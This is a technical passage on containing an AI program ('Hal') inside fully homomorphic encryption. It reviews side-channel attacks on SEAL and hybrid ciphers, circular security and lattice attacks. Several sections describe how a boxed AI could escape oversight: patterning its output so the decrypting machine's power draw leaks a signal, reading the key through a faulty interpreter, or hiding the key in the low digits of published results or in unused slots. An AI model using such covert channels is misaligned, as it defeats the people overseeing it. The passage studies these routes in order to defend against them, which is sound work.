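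Real ciphertexts use polynomials with 1,024 or more coefficients, but single numbers modulo 64 are enough to show the attack. Let Δ = 16, p₀ = 49 and p₁ = 13. For m = 2, u = 1, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −2, the ciphertext is c₀ = 82, which is 18 modulo 64, and c₁ = 11. An attacker who learns that e₂ is −2 can subtract it from c₁ to get 13u = 13, so u = 1. Subtracting p₀u and e₁ from c₀ gives 18 − 49 − 1 = −32, or 32 modulo 64. Dividing by 16 gives the message, 2, without the secret key.

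Aydin and colleagues therefore targeted the errors. SEAL drew each error from a bell curve and rounded it to a whole number between −41 and 41. The code then took one of three paths, depending on whether the number was positive, negative or zero. Each path ran different instructions and left a different pattern in the power trace, so the researchers could identify the sign correctly every time. To find the size of each error, they compared the trace with templates, statistical profiles of how much power the device draws for each value, which they had built from 220,000 practice runs.

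The templates identified −1 correctly in 95.7% of tests, but identified 1 correctly in only 31.8%. Many positive numbers have the same Hamming weight, so they are hard to tell apart. If the number is negative, the code also removes its minus sign, so the attacker sees it in two binary forms. For example, −2 and −3 contain the same number of 1s in the format computers use for negative numbers, but 2 and 3 don't.

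SEAL draws new errors for every encryption, so the attacker has only one trace. Aydin and colleagues used a standard method to estimate the work needed to solve an LWE problem with partial information. Knowing only the signs of the errors reduced the estimate from 2¹²⁸ operations to about 2⁸⁴. Knowing their sizes as well reduced it to 2 to the power 4.4, or about 21 operations. This last figure may be too low, because it comes from sample measurements in which the templates gave the right value a probability close to 1. Across all the tests, they were usually wrong about positive numbers.

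The experiment ran SEAL 3.2 on a processor with a 1.5 MHz clock, thousands of times slower than a laptop's. The attackers practiced on the same device they later attacked. Microsoft replaced the sampling code in SEAL 3.6, released in November 2020.

### Reading the key as the machine generates it

In *Leaking Secrets in Homomorphic Encryption with Side-Channel Attacks*, Aydin and Aysu attacked key generation in a later version of SEAL, 4.1. They used CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, with a secret key of 4,096 coefficients, each −1, 0 or 1. SEAL applies a number theoretic transform (NTT) to the key, a relative of the fast Fourier transform that speeds up polynomial multiplication.

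The first stage of the NTT takes the coefficients in pairs. For each pair (x, y), it computes x + ry and x − ry, where r is a public constant. Each coefficient is 0, 1 or −1, so there are only nine possible pairs, and the attacker has to decide which of nine patterns a piece of the trace matches. SEAL's storage format makes this easier because it stores −1 as q − 1, where q is a large prime. For one of the primes in the experiment, the stored values of 0, 1 and −1 have Hamming weights (the number of 1s in binary) of 0, 1 and 8.

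Aydin and Aysu trained one neural network to recognize the pair from the addition and another from the subtraction, then multiplied the two networks' scores. In one case, the addition network gave pair 2 a score of 0.52 and pair 5 a score of 0.48, while the subtraction network gave them 0.15 and 0.83. The products are about 0.08 and 0.40, so the attack chose pair 5, which was correct. The networks were right 92% and 94% of the time separately, and 98.3% together.

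These results were for code compiled without optimization. With full optimization, the compiler removed the memory reads that had leaked the key, but Aydin and Aysu found other leaking reads slightly earlier in the same calculation and used them to recover each coefficient with 98.6% accuracy. Both attacks needed only one trace of the key generation they targeted, which ran on an ARM Cortex-M4F, a small processor for embedded devices, at 12 MHz.

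At 98.6% accuracy, about 57 of the 4,096 coefficients would still be wrong, and the attacker wouldn't know which. However, the networks' scores would show which guesses were doubtful, and the public key provides thousands of noisy equations that the correct coefficients must satisfy. Finishing the attack would probably be much easier than breaking the encryption from scratch.

They also attacked code protected by a common defense, which inserts delays of random length between arithmetic operations so that the attacker doesn't know where in the trace to look. They divided the trace into short windows and trained another network to recognize the ones containing the target operations. The key-recovery attack could then proceed as before. They concluded that random delays don't protect the NTT, though they gave no separate accuracy figure for the delayed code. They suggested shuffling the order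 of operations instead, but didn't test it.

### Decryption uses the same key again and again

Neither paper attacks decryption, though both describe doing so as a relatively straightforward extension of earlier attacks on similar encryption. An attacker can collect many decryption traces involving the same key, so the attack can work even if each trace reveals much less.

In the toy scheme, decryption multiplies each entry of a ciphertext's vector by the matching entry of the secret key. Suppose an observer records the decryption of three ciphertexts whose vectors begin with 13, 31 and 44. The observer knows these numbers because ciphertexts aren't secret. In binary, they have weights 3, 5 and 3. If the first key entry is 1, the products have the same weights, and the power draw rises and falls with them. If it is 0, all three products are 0 and the power draw stays flat. A noisy meter requires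 more traces, but the average still fits one guess better than the other.

Nkotto (2025) uses methods related to correlation power analysis against ML-KEM, a key-exchange standard that, like many FHE schemes, relies on a form of LWE. The attack recovers the whole secret key from at most 40 traces of decryption, while an earlier version needed about 300. ML-KEM isn't homomorphic, and FHE keys are much longer, so these trace counts may not apply to FHE.

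Researchers have also attacked client devices that use hybrid homomorphic encryption. FHE ciphertexts are large, so the client encrypts its data with a compact cipher and sends the server that cipher's key once, encrypted under FHE. The server decrypts the data homomorphically, which leaves it encrypted only under FHE. Hybrid encryption would be a tempting way to load a terabyte-sized program into a box.

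Aikata, Czuprynko and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Securing Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Against Power Analysis*, attacked one such cipher, HERA. Its key is 16 numbers, each below 65,537 in their experiment. The device multiplies each number by a constant that anyone can compute and adds the result to its working data. The researchers predicted the Hamming weight of the result in each trace for every possible value of a key number, then kept the value whose predictions best matched the measurements. In tests on 100 random keys, about 40 traces were enough to recover the whole key.

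*Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption Resistance to Side-Channel Attacks* (Pace, Pelletier and Vaudenay, 2026) describes an attack that needed 35,000 traces to recover the 2,048-bit key of Elisabeth-b4, a cipher designed for use with TFHE.

| Attack | Step attacked | Traces of the victim's device | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aydin and colleagues | BFV encryption, SEAL 3.2 | 1 | The encryption errors, and from them the message |
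| Aydin and Aysu | CKKS key generation, SEAL 4.1 | 1 | 98.3% or 98.6% of key coefficients |
| Aikata and colleagues | Encryption with HERA | About 40 | The cipher's whole key |
| Pace and colleagues | Encryption with Elisabeth-b4 | 35,000 | The cipher's whole key |
| Nkotto | ML-KEM decryption (not homomorphic) | At most 40 | The whole secret key |

Someone who stole a hybrid cipher's key could decrypt the boxed program on its way to the evaluator and then run it without a box. The thief could not decrypt the boxed program's output, which is encrypted under the FHE key.

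### Timing, caches and what libraries now do about them

An attacker without a power meter may still be able to run software on the key holder's processor. Programs on the same processor share a fast memory called the cache, and a program that times its own memory accesses can often detect what another has just used. *Cache-Timing Attack on the SEAL Homomorphic Encryption Library* presents such an attack on SEAL's private-key operations, which was possible because the running time of a multiplication routine varied with the data.

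The routine uses Barrett's method, which finds a remainder without doing the division. To reduce a number modulo 61, a program can multiply it by 67 and divide by 4,096, which is a shift in binary. The result, rounded down, is a good estimate of how many times 61 fits into the number. For 1,000, the estimate is 16, and 1,000 − 16 × 61 leaves 24, the correct remainder. For 1,220, the estimate is 19, which is one too low, so 61 is left over and the program must subtract 61 once more to get 0. If the code skips this last subtraction when it isn't needed, its running time depends on the number.

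Constant-time code always does the subtraction and then selects the right result, much as an evaluator computes both sides of a branch. But a compiler may turn the selection back into a branch. In Aydin and Aysu's optimized build of SEAL, a selection in the source code became a conditional jump in the machine code. SEAL 3.7.3 added an option that removes branches from critical functions if somebody has maliciously inserted compiler settings, according to Microsoft's *Releases* page.

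In *RFC*, a post on the forum of OpenFHE, another widely used library, the user bader also proposed removing such branches. The post offered constant-time versions of the modular arithmetic that decryption uses, with a barrier to stop the compiler from putting the branches back. A maintainer invited bader to submit the code for review. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* discuss attacks that use decrypted results, but not timing or power attacks. The documentation for Zama's *tfhe 1.7.0*, a TFHE library, says that it has no side-channel mitigation yet but that later versions will include some.

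Experience with other encryption software suggests that the work could take a while. According to libntruprime (2026), the website of a library for a competing cipher, the reference code for ML-KEM was supposed to run in constant time, but its developers had to patch it three times after researchers demonstrated three different timing attacks.

Constant-time code also doesn't stop power attacks. Aydin and Aysu read the key from the power use of SEAL's basic NTT step, although they note that this step already ran in constant time, which ruled out an earlier timing attack.

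### What the boxed program can influence

Key generation happens before Hal runs, and the key holder can do it before Hal's code exists. Hal can't affect the machine's emissions during key generation, so it is a side channel but not a covert channel. But anyone who extracts the key from a recording of those emissions can later read the evaluator's memory, including any message Hal leaves there.

The encrypting machine holds Hal's code as a file and doesn't execute it, so Hal can't respond to anything or send out the results of its thinking. But whoever wrote the file can still choose its contents, and a long run of 1s followed by a long run of 0s might show up in the power trace. To reduce the damage from a leak, the key holder can encrypt the program with a public key, so that the encrypting machine never has the secret key. An observer could still learn Hal's code from that machine, which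 is dangerous in itself, but couldn't decrypt the output.

Decryption is the only step that uses the secret key on something Hal has influenced. Hal can't choose the numbers in the output ciphertext, but it does choose the message, and after decryption that message is unencrypted in the registers of the key holder's machine.

Suppose Hal's output is one megabyte long. Hal can fill some stretches with 1s and others with 0s, and the machine that decrypts the output will draw more power while writing the 1s than while writing the 0s. Its power draw then carries a signal that Hal chose in advance, even if the operators delete the file without looking at it. Hal doesn't need to know when the decryption will happen, because the pattern is in the data.

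### Filtering the output before decrypting it

Christiano's scheme tests Hal's output while it is still encrypted and decrypts only the one-bit result. A machine in a sealed room could instead decrypt the output, run the same test and let out only the answer, but it would then handle eight million bits of Hal's choosing rather than one. The test's running time and memory accesses could also depend on those bits, because the machine would process them as ordinary data. When the test runs under encryption, the evaluator does all that work, and its emissions reveal nothing about the data.

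Filtering also matters within a single ciphertext. Schemes such as BFV and CKKS often pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, in positions called slots, and decrypting the ciphertext reveals all of them. OpenFHE warns that its function for adding up slots can leave extra information in the slots that don't hold the result. It suggests multiplying the encrypted slots by a list of 0s and 1s before decryption. If the slots hold 17, 5, 9 and 2 and only the first should come out, the evaluator multiplies them by 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the key holder decrypts 17, 0, 0 and 0. The multiplication uses up some of the computation depth that a leveled scheme allows.

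In a box, the public interpreter should clear the unused slots in every output, because Hal would have a strong incentive to put something in them. Clearing them doesn't address the ciphertext's noise, which can also depend on what Hal computed.

A small output also makes key recovery harder, because attacks that combine many traces need many decryptions under one key. An observer gets a thousand traces if the key holder decrypts a thousand output ciphertexts, far more than the 40 that were enough for ML-KEM, but only one if the filter leaves a single ciphertext. The operators should generate a new key for each run so that traces of the same key don't accumulate across runs. They would still need to guard against single-trace attacks.

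### Separate machines and masked keys

The machines that handle a box's secret key are easier to shield than the 131-B2 was. A sealed metal enclosure was a serious nuisance for Army stations, which needed their cipher machines running all day and their operators able to reach the controls. A box's key holder only has to generate one key and later decrypt one bit. The machine can be slow, run for a short time and do nothing else, and it doesn't matter if it gets warm. Evaluation may take months, but it can happen in an ordinary data center.

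Keeping key operations on their own machine stops cache attacks from other programs, as long as those programs never run there. Power and radiation signals can still leave the machine. libntruprime (2024) notes that physical distance from an attacker's sensors tends to make attacks using such signals much more expensive, but that keeping this distance is often infeasible. It should usually be feasible for a dedicated machine, though the operators can't be sure how much distance is enough, since that depends on the attacker's equipment.

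Another defense is to change the computation so that its emissions depend less on the key. One way to do this, now called masking, is to split the secret into random shares. In the toy scheme, the key holder could split the key entry 1 into 40 and 25, which add up to 65, or 1 modulo 64. To multiply the entry by 13, the machine computes 13 × 40 = 520, which is 8 modulo 64, and 13 × 25 = 325, which is 5. These add up to 13, the correct product. Next time, the machine uses a different random split, such as 7 and 58. Either share alone looks random, so an observer who measures only one learns nothing about the key.

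Additions and multiplications by public numbers work on each share separately. Multiplying two secrets is harder because, if x is split into x₀ and x₁, and y into y₀ and y₁, the machine has to compute x₀y₀, x₀y₁, x₁y₀ and x₁y₁. Adding x₀y₀ to x₁y₀ would give x·y₀, which depends on all of x. Aikata and colleagues therefore add a fresh random number before combining the products and subtract it from the other share of the result. They also had to rewrite parts of the code in assembly language, because two shares passing through the same register in succession can leak a combination of both.

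Aikata and colleagues built this defense for HERA, tested it with a standard leakage test, and extended it to another cipher, PASTA. In FHE decryption, the product a·s is easy to mask because the vector a is public, but the rounding afterwards is harder to mask because its result depends on both shares together.

Masking works best against attacks that average over many traces. If a single trace is clear enough to read both shares, the attacker can add them to recover the masked value. Aydin and colleagues therefore don't recommend masking against their attack and suggest shuffling or other randomization instead, preferably combining several defenses. According to libntruprime, the security of masking is hard to evaluate, and many masked implementations have turned out to be broken.

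Masking is less useful than isolation for a box that decrypts one bit under each key, because the observer gets only one trace anyway. Masking would help more if the operators wanted to ask Hal many questions under the same key.

### Erasing and destroying the key

Erasing every copy of a secret key from a machine prevents the key from leaking if someone later measures or steals that machine. Microsoft says that SEAL automatically clears secret key data from memory when a program has finished with the objects that hold it. This doesn't remove copies that the program saved to a disk or a backup. Microsoft also warns that the size of a compressed secret key can, at least in theory, reveal information about the key, and suggests saving it uncompressed if this is a concern.

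Christiano advised the most paranoid operators to destroy the key altogether. How much this achieves depends on when they do it. If they destroy the key only after decrypting the test's one-bit answer, nobody can then be tempted or tricked into decrypting more of Hal's output, but Hal has still influenced one decryption. If the answer is yes, they also lose the certified AI's code unless they decrypt what they need first.

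If the operators destroy the key before Hal starts, no machine will ever decrypt anything Hal writes, which closes the covert channel through decryption. This would suit Terrisse's version of the box, which is meant to reveal nothing. Getting an answer from Hal would require the special cryptographic tool that Christiano mentioned, which reveals one message without the key. The operators would have to prepare this tool before destroying the key, and it would be another public object whose security they had to trust.

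Neither choice protects against an observer who recorded measurements of the machine during key generation. Even if the operators shred the key a minute later, the observer may have years to analyze the trace. The operators therefore need the strongest shielding during key generation, when they may be least worried because Hal isn't running yet. They also can't destroy every form of the key, because the evaluator needs an encrypted copy of it for as long as Hal runs.

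## The evaluation key and the assumption of circular security

In most FHE schemes, the key holder encrypts the secret key under itself and gives the result to the evaluator. The security of a cryptographic box depends on this encrypted copy not weakening the encryption, which nobody has proved.

### Why the chain of keys has to close

A key holder can avoid encrypting a key under itself by using a chain of keys. Suppose the boxed program starts encrypted under key 1. The key holder publishes key 1 encrypted under key 2, key 2 encrypted under key 3, and so on. Whenever the noise gets too high, the evaluator bootstraps with the next encrypted key, which also moves the program to the next key in the chain. The computation has to stop when the chain runs out.

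A chain of keys of fixed length is as safe as the basic encryption, and the proof works backward from the end. In a chain of three keys, key 2 encrypts key 1, key 3 encrypts key 2, and no published ciphertext contains key 3. By semantic security, the key holder could therefore encrypt zeros in place of key 2 and nobody would notice. After that change, no ciphertext contains key 2 either, so the key holder could also encrypt zeros in place of key 1. The program's own ciphertext is then as safe as in a scheme with no evaluation key.

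To allow unlimited computation, the key holder closes the chain by publishing key 3 encrypted under key 1, or uses a single key and encrypts it under itself. The proof then has no key to start from, because every key is encrypted in some ciphertext. According to Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan, encrypting keys in a cycle like this is still the only known way to build a scheme of unlimited depth from LWE.

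Ordinary semantic security doesn't cover encrypting a key under itself. The attacker in the security game has to supply the messages, and an attacker who doesn't know the key can't supply it as one. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali pointed out the danger when they introduced semantic security in the 1980s, but formal study of it began only about two decades later. A key can also be encrypted under itself by accident, for example when full-disk encryption software encrypts a file containing its own key.

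### A secure scheme that fails on its own key

To define circular security, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan give the attacker more to start with. Let k be the secret key and Pub(k) whatever the scheme already publishes about it. A function ψ writes the key as a list of messages that the scheme can encrypt. The scheme is circular secure for ψ if it remains semantically secure when the attacker starts with

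(Pub(k), Enc_k(ψ(k))).

For the toy key (1, 0, 1), ψ could list the messages 1, 0 and 1, and the attacker would start with three ciphertexts. The choice of ψ matters because one scheme may encrypt the entries of its key, another their binary digits, and a third the products of those digits.

It is easy to construct a scheme that is semantically secure but not circular secure. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan's example modifies any secure scheme so that it outputs the message unencrypted if the message is the secret key. This makes almost no difference in the ordinary semantic security game, because the attacker would have to guess the key to submit it, and one guess at a random 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. But when the key holder encrypts the secret key to make an evaluation key, the scheme outputs it in the clear.

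Nobody would build such a scheme on purpose, but semantic security alone can't guarantee circular security even when a scheme encrypts its key one bit at a time, as many FHE schemes do, or when two keys encrypt each other. An encryption procedure that receives a single 0 or 1 can't recognize it as part of the key. Cryptographers have nevertheless constructed more elaborate schemes that are semantically secure but fail when they encrypt their key bit by bit, and others that fail when two or more keys form a cycle. A proof of circular security for FHE therefore has to use some special property of LWE.

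### What follows from LWE itself

LWE encryption has the useful property that anyone can turn an encryption of 0 into an encryption of an entry of the secret key, without knowing the key. Suppose an encryption of 0 in the toy scheme has a = (13, 50, 27) and an error of 2, so that b = 40 + 0 + 2 = 42. Subtracting the scaling factor, 16, from the first entry of a changes the vector to (61, 50, 27) modulo 64 and leaves b at 42. To decrypt, the key holder computes 61 + 27 = 88, which is 24 modulo 64, and subtracts it from 42 to get 18. This rounds to 16 and decrypts to 1, the first entry of the key. Subtracting 16 from the second entry of a instead gives a ciphertext that decrypts to 0, the second entry of the key.

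Anyone can turn an encryption of 0 into an encryption of a key entry without knowing the key. Lowering the first entry of a by 16 lowers a·s by 16 times the first key entry, so the ciphertext decrypts to that key entry instead of 0. Since an attacker could make these encrypted key entries from encryptions of 0, it learns nothing from being given them.

In a full-size scheme the key entries can be large numbers, and FHE usually needs encryptions of their binary digits, which this trick doesn't directly provide. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan found a way around this for moduli that are powers of 2. In their proof, they start from a version of LWE whose secret entries are all 0 or 1, use those entries as the last digits of the new key's entries, and choose all the other digits themselves. They can then encrypt the last digits with the trick, and they can encrypt the other digits because they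 know their values.

The resulting statement, called linear circular LWE, follows from ordinary LWE, but the key must be longer and the noise larger. If security is to rest on the hardness of LWE with 1,000 secret entries and a 32-bit modulus, the theorem requires a key of at least 2 × 1,000 × 32 = 64,000 entries.

This result isn't known to be enough for FHE, because the evaluator also needs encryptions of products of key entries to multiply. The trick fails for products because turning an encryption of 0 into an encryption of s₁s₂ would require subtracting 16·s₂ from the first entry of a, which can't be done without knowing s₂.

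Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan therefore state a quadratic version, circLWE, which assumes that LWE remains hard even when the attacker has encryptions of the products of all pairs of binary digits in the key. They append a 1 to the key, so the products include the digits themselves. They conjecture that circLWE follows from ordinary LWE but haven't proved it. Yang, Yu and Susilo still had to assume circular-secure LWE in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Chosen-Ciphertext Security from LWE* (August 2026), for a scheme that also resists attackers who can request decryptions.

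They proved that any method for distinguishing circLWE ciphertexts from random numbers would also recover the whole key from ciphertexts with less noise. They also proved that if circLWE holds for one key, it holds for a group of keys in which each one encrypts all the others, so a key holder who used several keys for different parts of a box would need no further assumption.

### Which schemes the assumption covers

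Each FHE scheme used to have its own circular security assumption, which depended on how the scheme encoded its key. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan showed that circLWE is enough for several of the main LWE-based schemes. These include Brakerski's 2012 scheme, the 2013 scheme of Gentry, Sahai and Waters (GSW), and two later bootstrapping methods based on GSW.

A small change to a scheme can mean that its security proof no longer applies. In Brakerski's scheme, a key with 1,000 entries of 32 bits requires an evaluation key of about 131 terabytes. A common optimization reduces this to about 4 terabytes by encrypting the digits of products instead of the products of digits. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan state in their introduction that circLWE covers both versions. In their detailed analysis, however, they find no way to derive the smaller evaluation key from the larger one, and they conclude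 that the optimized scheme seems to require a different and possibly stronger assumption.

Practical schemes such as BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE avoid evaluation keys of this size by using ring-LWE, which replaces long lists of numbers with polynomials. Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan caution that their results don't apply directly to ring-LWE. The proofs would need adapting, and ring schemes also publish other encrypted forms of the key. To move numbers between the slots of a packed ciphertext, for example, the evaluator needs an encryption of the secret polynomial with x replaced by a power of x. If the secret is 1 + x², in a ring where x⁴ = −1, replacing x with x³ gives 1 + x⁶, which equals 1 − x². The key holder encrypts this new polynomial under the original key. So even a proof of the circLWE conjecture wouldn't settle the security of these practical schemes.

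There is also little evidence from attempted attacks. In the slides for a 2024 talk on the same work, *Learning with Errors, Circular Security & Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan reported no known attacks on the circular security of FHE, but also no attempts at cryptanalysis. They suggested publishing challenge problems, as cryptographers have done for RSA and ordinary lattice problems.

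Researchers have broken some assumptions that resemble circular security and had been proposed as a basis for program obfuscation. These assumptions also gave the attacker hints that let anyone read a program's output. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, found that earlier attacks used either the hints or information about the noise that the hints exposed, and did not break the circular encryptions themselves. FHE evaluation keys contain no such hints, so these attacks are only weak evidence against FHE, but they show that a plausible assumption of this general kind can be false.

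### Ways to avoid encrypting a key under itself

A leveled scheme requires only the ordinary LWE assumption, but a deeper computation needs larger parameters or a longer chain of keys. Suppose a box bootstraps after each layer of gates and each link in its key chain is 100 megabytes. A run of 2³⁰ layers, which would last about 12 days at one layer per millisecond, would need about 107 petabytes of evaluation keys.

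The key holder could instead make new links while the program runs, which would let it run indefinitely without a circular encryption. However, a machine with secret keys would have to keep working for as long as Hal did, and an eavesdropper could measure its emissions each time it made a link. Hal couldn't use those emissions to signal, because the new links wouldn't depend on anything Hal computed.

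Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) offers another way to avoid circular security. It scrambles a circuit so that nobody can tell which of two circuits of the same size and with the same outputs was the original. The key holder could publish an obfuscated program that generates links of a key chain on request, so the chain would never have to loop back to an earlier key. According to Bitansky and Solomon (2023), FHE based on iO requires subexponential hardness, meaning that the underlying problems must resist even attackers whose running time grows faster than any polynomial in the key length.

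The best-supported forms of iO also rest on three separate assumptions, one of which concerns bilinear maps, a tool from elliptic-curve cryptography that quantum computers could break. Hsieh and colleagues proposed a lattice-based replacement meant to resist quantum attacks, but it relies on a new assumption about circular encryptions with hints. Using it in a box to avoid assuming circular security would require a stronger form of that same assumption.

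Obfuscation is also far too slow. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said that provably secure versions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, according to the Turkish news report *Vitalik Buterin gizli oylama için yeni bir kriptografi yolu önerdi*. He said improvements might eventually reduce this to a day on a powerful graphics card.

Bitansky and Solomon achieved homomorphic computation of unlimited depth without assuming circular security or subexponential hardness. They use functional encryption, in which each key reveals only one function of the data. Most security proofs treat the attacker as a black box and use only its answers. Their proof also takes the attacker's running time into account, with the help of cryptographic puzzles.

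The proof covers uniform attackers, which use one method for all key lengths. A non-uniform attacker may also have special advice for each length, such as a table that took centuries to compute. To cover these attackers, Bitansky and Solomon add a widely believed assumption, essentially that such advice can't speed up every computation by an arbitrarily large polynomial factor. The result shows that FHE doesn't inherently need circular security, but functional encryption for general programs is itself far from practical.

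### An interpreter that lets the program read the key

Even a circular-secure scheme can expose its key if the interpreter passes the encrypted key to the boxed program as data. The evaluator can compute on an encrypted key bit just as it can on any other encrypted bit. In one of their proofs, Micciancio and Vaikuntanathan turn an encryption of a key s into an encryption of another key, s + r. Bootstrapping also computes on the encrypted key, but only with a fixed decryption circuit that outputs the message, not the key.

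Suppose a careless designer stores the encrypted key directly after Hal's memory and lets the interpreter read from both. In the earlier example of a memory scan, storing the toy key after the four cells gives the list 5, 9, 2, 7, 1, 0, 1. If Hal reads cell 4, counting from 0, the scan returns an encryption of 1, the first entry of the key. Hal works with values inside the encryption, so it can use this 1 just as it uses its own data. It can get the rest of the key with two more reads.

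The evaluator's emissions would still reveal nothing, because the attacker in the security game can run the same faulty interpreter. Hal would know the key but couldn't pass it to anyone through the evaluator.

Hal's output becomes dangerous when someone decrypts it. A key of 4,096 entries, each −1, 0 or 1, contains about 6,500 bits, so it fits in 812 bytes. Hal could hide it in the last digits of a long table of results, and operators who published the table would also publish the key. Anyone who had recorded the evaluator's ciphertexts could then read Hal's entire memory. The operators might not have tried to keep those ciphertexts private, since they are supposed to be safe to reveal.

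If a filter lets out only one bit per run and every run uses a new key, Hal can reveal at most one bit about each key. A chain of keys doesn't solve the problem, because while Hal runs under key 5, the evaluator holds an encryption of key 4 under key 5, and a faulty interpreter could pass it to Hal. Hal's output could then expose every recorded ciphertext from when Hal ran under key 4.

Giving Hal a copy of the evaluation key as a public file is much less serious. The person preparing the box would encrypt the numbers in the file as ordinary data, so Hal would see the same ciphertexts as an outside observer and would still have to break them to learn the key. Connecting the encrypted key bits directly to Hal's inputs is the mistake, because it in effect removes that layer of encryption for Hal.

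Designers can check for the mistake before the run, because the interpreter's list of memory cells is public. As long as the list contains no part of the evaluation key, Hal can't read the key through a bad address. If it tries to read a cell that isn't on the list, every indicator bit is 0 and the scan returns 0.

### Lattice attacks in 2026

Every LWE-based scheme, leveled or not, also depends on certain lattice problems being hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points made up of all the whole-number combinations of some starting vectors. Without errors, the right-hand sides of the LWE equations would be the coordinates of a lattice point. The errors move that point slightly off the grid, and an attacker who finds the nearest grid point can recover the key. Finding it is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows a feasible method for the hundreds of dimensions that real schemes use.

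In 2005, Oded Regev proved that random LWE problems are at least as hard to solve as the worst cases of several standard lattice problems. The difficulty of those worst cases is a conjecture, and in 2026 researchers used AI to test assumptions of this kind.

In July, Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. An Anthropic researcher had developed it with Mythos Preview, an AI model. Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, used a hidden symmetry in HAWK's key lattice to reduce key recovery to finding shortest vectors in lattices of about half the dimension, which is 257 for n = 512. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew the scheme on July 29. The attack still takes exponential time and doesn't extend to lattice cryptography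 in general.

On October 26, OpenAI published an AI-produced refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers then used the result to attack the structured lattices used in ring-LWE, which have extra algebraic symmetry. These attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

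A larger theoretical advance followed on November 30, when Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found by its unreleased Claude models, for some problems in ring-LWE and the closely related module-LWE. For lattices with a fixed number of polynomial components, the running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n, where n is the polynomial degree. Ignoring constants, n to the power log₂ n rises from 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 1,024 to 2²²⁵ at n = 32,768, while an exponential running time of 2 to the power n/8 would rise from 2¹²⁸ to 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

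The algorithm's actual constants are enormous. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a group of cryptographers, examined the algorithm before its release. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards for encryption and signatures. Older attacks on these standards are much faster but still infeasible. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the two researchers who proposed circLWE, told NPR in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers at least as large as the Earth.

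Improvements to the algorithm may threaten FHE more than they threaten the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The standards keep the polynomial degree at 256 and reach higher security levels by adding more polynomials. FHE schemes instead raise the degree, often to tens of thousands, to make room for longer computations, and the new algorithm's advantage over older attacks appears as the degree grows. This doesn't mean that FHE is now weak. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the modulus, the size of the errors and the number of polynomials also have a large effect on whether an attack succeeds. CIRG's cost estimate covers only the standards, not FHE.

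Buterin made a similar distinction between FHE schemes, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*. The algorithm affects the problems behind efficient schemes such as BFV and CKKS, but not the much slower GSW, which uses plain LWE. Anthropic said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) that the algorithm lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, but that three other papers released that day raised its confidence in unstructured ones. CIRG likewise sees the findings as meaningful evidence for the security of mainstream systems based on unstructured lattices.

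Plain LWE therefore looks like the safer choice for a box, especially because the circLWE results also apply to it directly. But the computation would run much more slowly and need very large evaluation keys.

CIRG also recommends hybrids of schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that can replace a scheme quickly. A box could implement a hybrid by running one scheme's evaluator inside another scheme's encryption, so an attacker would have to break both. But the slowdowns would multiply, so if each scheme made computation a million times slower, the two together would make it a trillion times slower.

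The scheme can in principle be replaced partway through a run. The key holder encrypts the old key under the new scheme, and the evaluator uses it to bootstrap Hal's memory into the new scheme. This protects only the ciphertexts made after the change. Anyone who recorded the earlier ones can keep them and decrypt them once an attack on the old scheme becomes practical.

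## Information hidden in the noise of output ciphertexts, and its removal

Christiano's operators want to learn one bit from Hal, but the ciphertext that holds this bit may be thousands of bits long, and decrypting it exposes its noise along with the message. In the toy scheme, the noise in a decrypted sum came entirely from the random errors added during encryption. When an evaluator multiplies ciphertexts, the noise also depends on the encrypted values, so the key holder can learn something from it about the program's intermediate results.

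### The noise after one multiplication

The GSW scheme shows this most clearly. A GSW ciphertext of a bit μ₁ is a list of LWE ciphertexts. To multiply another ciphertext by this bit, the evaluator writes the other ciphertext in binary and adds up the entries of the list that correspond to its 1s. Let e₁ be the errors in the list, let x be the binary digits of the other ciphertext, and let that ciphertext hold the message m₂ with error e₂. Before rounding, the product decrypts to

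μ₁·(Δm₂ + e₂) + e₁·x = Δμ₁m₂ + μ₁e₂ + e₁·x.

The first term on the right is the product of the messages, and the other two are noise. FHE Textbook's *D-1.6 Homomorphic Ciphertext-to-Ciphertext Multiplication* derives the same kind of formula and drops the noise terms because they are too small to affect the decrypted message. But the noise term μ₁e₂ equals e₂ if the bit μ₁ is 1 and vanishes if μ₁ is 0.

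Suppose Δ is 16, m₂ is 0, e₂ is 4 and e₁·x is 3. The product of the messages is 0 whatever μ₁ is. Before rounding, though, the key holder sees 7 if μ₁ is 1 and 3 if μ₁ is 0. Both round to 0, but a key holder who knows the original errors can work out μ₁ from the unrounded value.

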